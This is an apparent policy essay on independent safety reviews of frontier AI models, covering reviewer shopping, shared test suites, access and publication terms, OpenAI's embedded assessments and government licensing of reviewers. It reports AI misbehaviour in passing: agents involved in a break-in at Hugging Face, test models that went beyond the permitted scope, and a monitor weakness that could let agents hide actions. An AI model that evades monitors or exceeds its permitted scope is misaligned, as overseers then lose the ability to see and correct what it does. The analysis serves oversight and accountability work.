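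The best-known common suite for safety is AILuminate, launched in December 2024 by MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI developers, chipmakers and academics. AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, suicide and child sexual exploitation, and AI models judge the answers. About 12,000 prompts are public so that developers can practise, and a similar number are hidden. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often it gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference model, so whoever chooses that model also sets the standard for those grades.

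AILuminate would make it harder to shop for a reviewer with easy questions about those hazards. It would do less for the reviews that matter most for frontier models, because it evaluates a chatbot's answers to single prompts. It does not test whether an agent can break into a network over several days, or whether a company would notice the break-in.

Governments control other suites. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 the American standards agency began offering tests on datasets that developers cannot see. Outside experts can submit questions in their own fields, so no single group writes the whole suite. The program started with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* reports that on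 3 August the White House announced it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but had not released the document or the measures that testers would use. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but outsiders need to see the measures to judge whether the test is demanding.

A single suite would also reduce the variety of tests. Suppose a model has a fault that any one reviewer's method has a 30% chance of finding. Five reviewers with independent methods would together have an 83% chance of finding it, while five who ran the same suite in the same way would still have a 30% chance. Developers could also learn what the suite covers and concentrate on those risks, even if they never saw the questions. The loss of variety is serious because much of the value of outside review comes from people who think of something the developer did not.

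### Hidden tasks, a minimum effort and room for other tests

Suite writers can slow the decay by keeping tasks hidden and replacing them regularly. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after auditing SWE-bench Verified, and now favours tests that experts write privately. If a suite's owner replaced the oldest quarter of the tasks every three months, no task would be in use for more than a year, and the owner could use the remaining tasks to compare old and new results. Even a year may be too long, given how quickly scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose. Replacement is also expensive if every new task needs as much checking as OpenAI gave SWE-bench Verified, and even that much checking was not enough.

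*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST guide that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions in general. A developer who trains a model on the fixed set can raise its accuracy on that set without making it more accurate in general. Safety decisions depend on the general accuracy, which a test suite measures better if it keeps drawing fresh questions of the same kind.

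Hidden tasks are also hard to keep secret. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's service, so every task had to pass through its computers. Reviewers would need the developer to promise not to store or study the tasks, or a way to run the model somewhere else.

The suite's rules could require a minimum level of elicitation. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few tasks first, allowing enough tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that more would hardly help, and checking that every task is solvable. In their tests, success on the easier benchmark rose steeply up to about 150,000 tokens, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. A reviewer who set a very low limit could therefore hide a capability, while one who exceeded the minimum would gain little. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of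 the tasks that the models failed, so the rules should also require reviewers to look at failures before reporting them.

The requirement should be a minimum because the best settings differ between models. If every reviewer had to use the same temperature, the suite would bring out one model's full ability and understate another's. A minimum lets a careful reviewer try harder, and it stops a developer from hiring a reviewer who barely tries.

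Some groundwork for such rules exists. The network of government institutes, since renamed, has members in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to UK AISI (2026). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network has agreed on a list of practices and open questions for automated tests. The best practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published in July also covers running a test, tracking its results and finding errors in it. Agreed practices are easier to turn into a minimum standard than scores that vary with the prompts used, such as 82.7 with one team's prompts and 73.3 with another's.

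Reviewers could all run a common core of tests and then use their own methods to keep some variety. If the core has a 30% chance of finding the fault in the earlier example, and each of five reviewers has a separate 15% chance of finding it with their own methods, their combined chance is 69%. This is lower than the 83% from five independent methods but much higher than the 30% from the common suite alone. The core would also give outsiders results to compare.

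This arrangement requires enough time for both parts. If the core tests had taken three days, SecureBio would have had one day left for its own work on Astra. Unless the rules also protected time for the reviewer's own tests, a developer could follow them in full and still prevent the reviewer from trying anything unexpected.

### Which kinds of shopping a suite blocks

A common suite works best against a developer that picks a reviewer for its easy questions, because every reviewer has to ask the same ones. It also prevents a developer from leaving out a whole subject, such as biology, if the suite covers it. A developer also gains less by replacing a strict reviewer, because the new one has to run the same suite.

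A common test suite can reduce the gain from commissioning several reviews and publishing the best, but only if its protocol is strict. As with credit ratings, a developer that publishes the best of four honest scores gains about one standard deviation, or 5 points in the example above. If stricter rules on elicitation, attempts and scoring reduced the standard deviation to 1 point, the gain would fall to about 1 point, which may not be worth three extra reviews unless the model is very close to the threshold.

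A developer can still run the suite privately on many versions of a model and send the reviewer the one with the most convenient score. To prevent this, the rules would have to require testing the version the developer releases, with and without its safeguards. A suite also cannot reveal reviews the developer keeps private, or stop a reviewer from describing a worrying score in reassuring words.

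The suite has the least effect on reviews that do not produce a score, such as METR's assessments of a company's argument that its models are safe. A developer can still look for a lenient reviewer for such reviews, and will have more reason to do so once the rest of the evaluation is strict.

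## Common terms for access, method and publication

Even a strict reviewer can only report on what it has seen. A developer that controls access, time and publication can therefore hire a reviewer with an excellent reputation and still get a mild report. Outsiders may find this harder to spot than if the developer had hired a lenient reviewer, because they trust the reviewer's reputation.

### How a strict reviewer comes to write a mild report

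Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 records of its work, and a reviewer can read 150 records a day and misses nothing. In four days, the time SecureBio had with Astra, the reviewer has a 45% chance of finding at least one case of misbehavior. In 20 business days, which AEF-1 treats as a common minimum, the chance is 95%. The table also assumes that half of all models have the fault, and shows what happens if the developer can get half of the reviewer's findings removed from the public report.

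| Terms of the review | Chance that the public learns of a fault | Chance that a model with no reported fault has one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days, all findings published | 95% | 5% |
| 20 days, half of findings removed | 48% | 34% |
| 4 days, all findings published | 45% | 35% |
| 4 days, half of findings removed | 23% | 44% |

The reviewer is equally strict in every row. Under the worst terms, a clean report barely raises readers' estimate above the 50% they started with, although they might reasonably take it as good news because the reviewer is demanding.

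A developer can also choose a kind of review that is unlikely to find the problem. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to confirm a developer's own work, and each can miss problems. A reviewer who reruns the developer's tests may confirm the score without asking whether the tests measure the right thing. One who examines the design of the tests can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran them. One who reads the developer's safety argument learns how the safeguards should work, but little about how they perform under stress. A developer that suspects its safeguards fail in practice can invite the best experts available to read its safety argument, and they may honestly find it sound.

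Public funding and technical expertise may not be enough for a government reviewer to verify a model's safeguards if the developer changes them after testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version and could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

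A reviewer can decline to give an opinion if conditions are poor. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the group's past assessments, records that in February 2026 it declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An open refusal prevents a developer from presenting a limited review as reassurance, but it also leaves the public with no review from that organisation, and the developer can still ask another reviewer.

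### Why reviewers accept poor terms

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that developers usually give reviewers non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. A reviewer negotiating alone may not know what terms others have accepted.

Suppose four reviewers would each value a review on full terms at 10 and a restricted one at 3, because even a little access teaches them something and lets them influence the developer. If only one reviewer insists on full terms, that reviewer gets nothing, since the developer goes to a rival. If all four insist, and the developer needs an outside review, it has to give full terms to one of them. Each reviewer then has a one in four chance of the work, worth 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 a reviewer could get by accepting restricted terms while the others hold out.

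If there were three reviewers and all insisted on common terms, each would gain 3.3. Accepting restricted work would be worth only 3, so none would have a reason to do it. A voluntary standard may therefore become harder to maintain as the field grows. But if a reviewer who broke the standard lost 1 in donations or reputation, accepting restricted work would be worth only 2, and even with four reviewers, all would insist on the common terms. Those terms therefore need to be public, so that donors and readers can see who has departed from them.

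This example also shows that reviewers gain from holding out together only if the developer needs a review. If it can release the model without one, they all get nothing. The White House accord gives its signatories some need for an outside reviewer, but a reviewer who accepts restricted terms may be enough to meet it.

### The proposed standards

Reviewers can use AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes, to show how their working conditions compare with an agreed minimum. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its current work at the company. Transluce can still accept restrictions, but readers will be able to compare them more easily with another reviewer's.

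Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed similar disclosures in *Audit Cards*. They want each report to state who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and their type of access to the model. A reader who knows that a reviewer had four days and no access to the model's internal workings can give the result less weight. However, disclosure helps only if somebody reads it, and it does not give the reviewer more time.

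The most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Concentrate on a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
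| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, auditors would need a way to verify that the company had not hidden a model, a training run or a set of records from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make this possible.

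The levels could discourage developers from buying a shallow review from a respected reviewer and relying on the reviewer's name, as they can now. If the report had to carry the label AAL-1, a buyer or official could see that a rival had obtained AAL-2. But this works only if the label is accurate. Reviewers who assign their own levels could start to compete by assigning higher ones than the reviews merit, much as emissions garages competed through leniency even though the law fixed the pass mark.

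Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and could change the scope of an audit as problems came up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held. Under this rule, a report on GPT-5.5's safeguards would have lapsed when OpenAI changed the configuration. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out reviews, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know better than most people what reviewers lack, but they would also benefit if developers had to provide more access.

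The Frontier Model Forum leaves much more to developers. It says that good reviews share certain features, such as independent judgement and a clear method, but it presents this as a description of current practice, not a standard. It suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold. This is a sensible way to save effort, but developers usually measure that distance with their own tests. If those tests were too weak, the developer would conclude that it needed only a limited check, which might not reveal the problem.

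OpenAI has meanwhile written much guidance of its own. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out its approach, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026), published six months later, gives advice on method. In September, OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before a reviewer publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A company that writes the rules for its reviewers can make a restriction look like normal practice before anyone else has had a say, though OpenAI knows its own systems and some of its advice may well be good.

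### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what a capable reviewer can do in little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no fee, as usual.

The investigators had access to far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A standard that lists which documents a reviewer may see, but does not allow enough time to read them, would not solve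 this problem.

METR also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, in a separate exercise with Redwood Research described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each group had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

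OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier reviews. They said they expected more openness in future. The exercise clearly made OpenAI's systems safer, and the summary was unflattering enough to make the news. But readers can't judge whether a summary is representative if they don't know what the company removed.

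The terms in June had been restrictive in a different way. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR stated this at the top of the page, which is good practice, but the people responsible for OpenAI's public image still had a veto over the publication of a safety review.

### The promise of employee-like access

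In September, developers promised outside evaluators much better access. Anthropic said it would embed them in the company, and on 12 September Altman committed OpenAI to giving them "employee-like access". Apollo Research wanted this kind of access because, it argued, many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model. A reviewer who can only send prompts to a finished model can't check this.

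METR said in October that good access for experiments on unreleased models would mean access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. This definition is useful because it bases access on what the work requires and uses the company's own researchers, who don't see everything either, as the standard.

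OpenAI announced its agreements with the four reviewers on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's rules for scope, security, disputes, employee interviews, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares each reviewer's task and the main limit on its work.

| Reviewer | Subject | Main access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
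| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, code and monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
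| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The reviewers also get different amounts of time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. OpenAI admits that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Some of these differences are reasonable, because the reviewers are studying different things. But without common terms, an outsider can't tell which restrictions come from the task and which from how hard the reviewer bargained.

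Goodfire's role is particularly hard to classify. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it would fit the Frontier Model Forum's category of extra expertise better than any form of independent check. The work is probably useful, but OpenAI lists Goodfire as an assessor alongside three groups that are supposed to reach conclusions about the company.

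As Mowshowitz points out, the four assignments also leave out a central question, whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The reviewers will see a lot of non-public information, so their work goes beyond an ordinary test of a finished model. But AAL-2 requires a broader assessment of the company, and the four narrow assignments together probably do not provide one.

The publication terms are better than the summer's. Apollo plans two reports and can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, and will say which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to that committee.

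The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious exception. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception by that model but work well on released ones, the public report could cover only the results on released models. The committee would know the other results, and Transluce could say that the restriction had affected its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a technical detail or the most important result.

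OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the reviewers would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Although nobody has agreed what embedding should involve, OpenAI could have started from AEF-1, an existing minimum that Transluce is already using to document its conditions.

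On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment they had agreed on. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The story deserves some caution because EconoTimes is a minor outlet and larger ones do not appear to have confirmed it. If the story is right, a standard would also need to stop developers from narrowing a review after they have announced it and received credit for it.

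### What employees can tell a reviewer

Reviewers need to talk to a company's employees, because documents rarely show what the company has failed to write down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. She said that only two of OpenAI's four reviewers seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

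UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo interviews, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says reviewers can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. For example, if an engineer says that the team switched off a monitor for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer may be mistaken. But it works badly when the only other evidence is in records outside Apollo's agreed scope, because OpenAI then controls both ways of proving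 the claim.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October has made these conversations more delicate. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this description and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

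Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since the employees may have broken a rule while helping a reviewer. Either way, employees who read about the dismissals and don't know exactly what they may discuss will probably say less to the next reviewer. A standard could reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance what employees may discuss, giving them a private way to contact the reviewer, and forbidding the company to punish anyone who follows the rules. Without such protection, reviewers with a right to interview employees may get only polite, careful answers.

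Balesni also said that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more in public. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations, and said nobody had a good answer. This is one side's account, but it fits the terms OpenAI later announced. A public promise is not much use to a reviewer if the contract defines access differently.

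### Waiting for the next invitation

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI is covering only computing costs, equipment and a temporary workspace. Transluce could still lose the broader access planned for a fuller assessment in early 2027. That assessment is meant to last about eight weeks, but the two sides have not settled the details. METR's second assignment also depends on a later agreement, so both groups have to report on OpenAI before they know how much access it will give them next time.

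Reviewers told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they feared being denied access in the future. A reviewer with this fear might describe an ambiguous early finding mildly and tell itself that it will learn more next year. It might be right, since better access could do more for safety than one harsh paragraph.

Reviewers don't always give in to pressure to be lenient, as METR's unwelcome findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic show. Transluce said openly that its access was not comparable to an employee's. But criticising the terms of a review is easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model.

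The simplest remedy would be to agree on the later assessment before the first one begins. OpenAI could sign a contract for two years of access that it could end only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, with an outside arbitrator deciding whether a breach had occurred. Transluce could then publish its first report without putting its second at risk. Transluce would still want another contract after two years, so the problem would return as the contract neared its end. Overlapping contracts would help, as would a rule requiring developers to accept any competent reviewer, although voluntary terms can't compel them to do this.

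### Security, trade secrets and hazardous findings

Developers have good reasons for some of their limits, because outside tests can be dangerous. OpenAI reports that in August Britain's AI Security Institute told it about a routine cybersecurity test in which models from OpenAI and another developer in some cases went beyond the permitted scope. The test ran in a controlled copy of a real network, but it shows why developers want rules for how reviewers run experiments. A standard could require sealed networks, company devices and constant monitoring, and still let the reviewer choose the tests and see all the results.

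Approval of individual staff is a harder issue. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Letting strangers examine unreleased models without any checks would be irresponsible, but a company could use the same power to keep out a researcher known for being severe, and cite security as the reason. Common terms could limit rejections to listed grounds and require the reviewer to publish how many of its staff the developer rejected.

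Trade secrets are probably the strongest reason for caution. CNA reports that developers worry about embedded staff taking confidential information to rivals. The risk grows as the system succeeds, because a reviewer that works for all the leading developers would know more about their methods than any competitor does. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These rules could deal with much of the problem, but they might make it harder for small nonprofits to hire, because many qualified people work for developers or would like to.

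A report that explains exactly how a model helped to design a pathogen could be as dangerous as the model. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details about biological, chemical or cyber threats, along with techniques for getting past safeguards. Reviewers could usually still say whether the model crossed the threshold and how confident they were. The risk of helping an attacker would rarely justify removing that conclusion.

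The same distinction can settle most arguments about timing. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and OpenAI's request for time to make repairs is based on the same reasoning. But if an AI company released a model a week after the review, customers could use it for almost three months before they learned of the problem. A standard could let the reviewer say immediately that a serious problem remained, and describe it once the company had fixed it or the 90 days had passed.

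Developers also have to release products on time, and a minimum of 20 business days is about four weeks, but reviewers can start some of the work on earlier versions. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A reviewer could spend 15 days finding weak points in an early version, then five days checking them in the release version. This would have suited the review of GPT-5.5, which lacked a final check. It would work less well if a late change introduced a problem that nobody knew to look for.

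Other reasons for withholding information do not belong in a standard. OpenAI's November announcement came in the same week that California sued the company over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others, ITPro reports. A company facing such a lawsuit has an obvious interest in what its reviewers write, and its lawyers may describe embarrassing material as confidential. Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from withholding information merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI makes the request and knows its own reasons. The rule would be much easier to enforce if a neutral expert who did not answer to OpenAI's board could read the disputed passage.

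A standard cannot list in advance every record a reviewer will need. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some methods depend on company secrets or on infrastructure that a developer cannot safely share, and a reviewer may only discover what is missing halfway through. Transluce's solution is to keep asking for more and to publish which requests OpenAI refuses. If every reviewer recorded its requests in the same format, readers could compare refusals across developers. A developer that called something too secret to show would then have to explain why its competitors were able to show it.

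## Licensing reviewers and certifying models

Reviewers who adopt common terms can't make a developer accept them, but a government can. It can require large developers to have their models reviewed, and it can decide who may review them. Most current proposals would give this job to private organisations that hold a government licence. Developers would usually still choose among these organisations, so licensing prevents them from shopping for a lenient reviewer only if even the most lenient licensed one is strict enough.

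### Regulatory markets

The theory behind these proposals comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, a paper they updated in 2026, argue that governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical rules for AI. Industry bodies have more expertise, but they aren't accountable to the public, and many of the decisions are political. For example, the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the industries concerned, has published statistical measures of bias in AI. Hadfield and Clark object that regulators, judges and juries should decide what counts as discrimination. They propose a market that works like this:

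1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, without saying how to achieve it.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

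Private regulators could write rules and collect fines, but Hadfield and Clark mainly want them to invent better tools. A bank regulator, for instance, might build software that automatically samples banks' transactions. For frontier models, independent firms would take over some of the test attacks that developers now run on their own models.

Companies would look for the cheapest and most convenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept this because they think licensing stops regulators from competing on leniency. If every regulator has to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence, regulators can compete only on cost and efficiency. This requires a government with enough expertise to measure the outcomes, and several regulators for companies to choose from. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might limit each regulator's market share. They also want companies to be able to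 switch regulators easily, which keeps regulators competitive but also lets a company go to another regulator when its own refuses to pass it.

A government can enforce outcomes only if bad results appear soon enough to measure. Suppose it expects a regulator's clients to have ten car accidents a year, and they have twenty. The chance of seeing that many by luck is less than 1%, so officials would have good reason to investigate. Catastrophes caused by AI models should be much rarer. Suppose each client of a strict reviewer has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and each client of a lenient reviewer has a 1% chance. With three clients each, the lenient reviewer still has an 86% chance of seeing no catastrophes in five years, compared with 98.5% for the strict one.

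Officials would therefore have to judge AI reviewers mostly by their methods. This requires some of the technical expertise that governments lack, and that lack was one of the main arguments for regulatory markets. Examining a few reviewers' proposals is still easier than writing every rule from scratch, but officials would have to be able to recognise a weak proposal.

### How to reward a licensed reviewer

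Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used evolutionary game theory to study which rewards would keep private regulators honest. In such models, players copy the strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. Bova and colleagues compared two types of reward. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

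They warn that bounties can easily fail, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely their regulator checks them. In a simplified example, a thorough method costs a reviewer 2 per client and catches 80% of unsafe developers, while a lax method costs nothing and catches 20%. Developers know which method their reviewer uses, and cut corners only if it is lax. The government pays 10 under either scheme and discovers half of the unsafe developers that reviewers miss.

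| What the government pays for | Lax reviewer's profit per client | Thorough reviewer's profit per client |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an unsafe developer | 2 | −2 |
| Every review, unless the reviewer missed something | 6 | 8 |

With bounties, the thorough reviewer loses money because its clients behave well and it has nobody to catch. With vigilant incentives, it earns more than the lax reviewer as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of the cases that reviewers miss. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend vigilant incentives.

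Shopping for reviewers makes the government's task harder. If the lax reviewer attracts twice as many clients as the thorough one, it earns 12 in the second scheme for every 8 that the thorough one earns. The government would then have to discover more than three-quarters of the missed cases to make thoroughness more profitable. A licence that a reviewer keeps until officials find a serious failure works much like a vigilant incentive, so it too can deter leniency only if somebody checks the reviewers' work often enough.

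### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring much of this model into American law. According to LegiScan, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925, which was introduced on 23 July and went to two committees. LegiScan showed no further action by early September.

The bill would create two kinds of review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety policies. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private reviewer licensed by the government. The IVO would assess whether the company's policies and safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

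**Choice of reviewer.** The developer hires the IVO, and the section on IVOs doesn't limit how often the developer can switch. It could still pick the most lenient licensed reviewer or replace a strict one. Suppose five IVOs have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of finding a particular fault. A developer that wants a mild report will choose the one with a 50% chance, however good the others are. If the government raised the minimum standard to 70%, the same developer would have to accept a 70% chance. When developers can choose freely, the minimum standard for a licence matters more than the average quality of the reviewers.

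**Methods.** Each applicant for a licence submits a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate, and also sets minimum requirements for assessments. Because the plans can differ, developers could compare them and choose the easiest. But a reviewer that materially departs from its plan can lose its licence, which makes it harder to soften the method for a particular client. Under the bill, officials would approve the basic method before the client had a say, which would be a real change from current practice. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she always works with her clients to define a good result.

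An IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a political outcome of the kind Hadfield and Clark want governments to set, but reviewers would find it hard to measure. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $100 billion, and two honest reviewers estimate the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 5% and 15%. The first puts the expected harm at $50 billion and passes the model, while the second puts it at $150 billion and fails it. A developer could get its model passed by choosing the first reviewer, unless the minimum requirements also specified how to estimate the risk.

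**Access.** The developer must give the IVO prompt access to systems, staff and unredacted records as far as the work reasonably requires. It may impose security rules only if they are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to $1 million a day. These provisions would do more than any other part of the bill to stop a developer from hiring a strict reviewer and then limiting what it can see. They would also have ruled out several restrictions OpenAI placed on its reviewers in November, although developers and reviewers could still argue over what was reasonably necessary.

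**Payment.** In the yearly compliance audits, a developer may not make any payment depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs does not ban payment by result. The Under Secretary could add a ban, because the bill calls for rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding. The omission is still odd, because an IVO's judgement about a model matters more than an auditor's finding that a company followed its own policy.

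**Loss of licence.** The government must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety. The IVO can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended adequate repairs, and the models fell short because the developer didn't make them. This gives reviewers a strong reason to report problems in writing. Some may protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. The government can also revoke a licence when new technology makes the reviewer's methods obsolete, so a reviewer couldn't rely on an old, easy test for long.

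**Immunity.** Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except over a death or serious injury, and then only with clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue, even if the IVO had lied about the model. The section on IVOs forbids them to lie but sets fines only for developers, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its licence.

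The rules on payment and immunity affect how tempting a false pass would be. In the earlier example, a reviewer has five clients, a fee of 2 and future business worth 20, and it loses both the fee and the client if it refuses a pass. Suppose lawsuits would cost it another 10 if somebody exposed a false pass.

| Rules | Lost by refusing a pass | Lost if exposed | Chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
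|---|---|---|---|
| Fee depends on the result, no lawsuits | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Fixed fee, no lawsuits | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Fixed fee, lawsuits allowed | 4 | 30 | 13% |

Under a ban on payment by result, a reviewer receives the same fee for the current review whatever it finds. This reduces the incentive to be lenient but does not remove it, because the client can still take its future business elsewhere.

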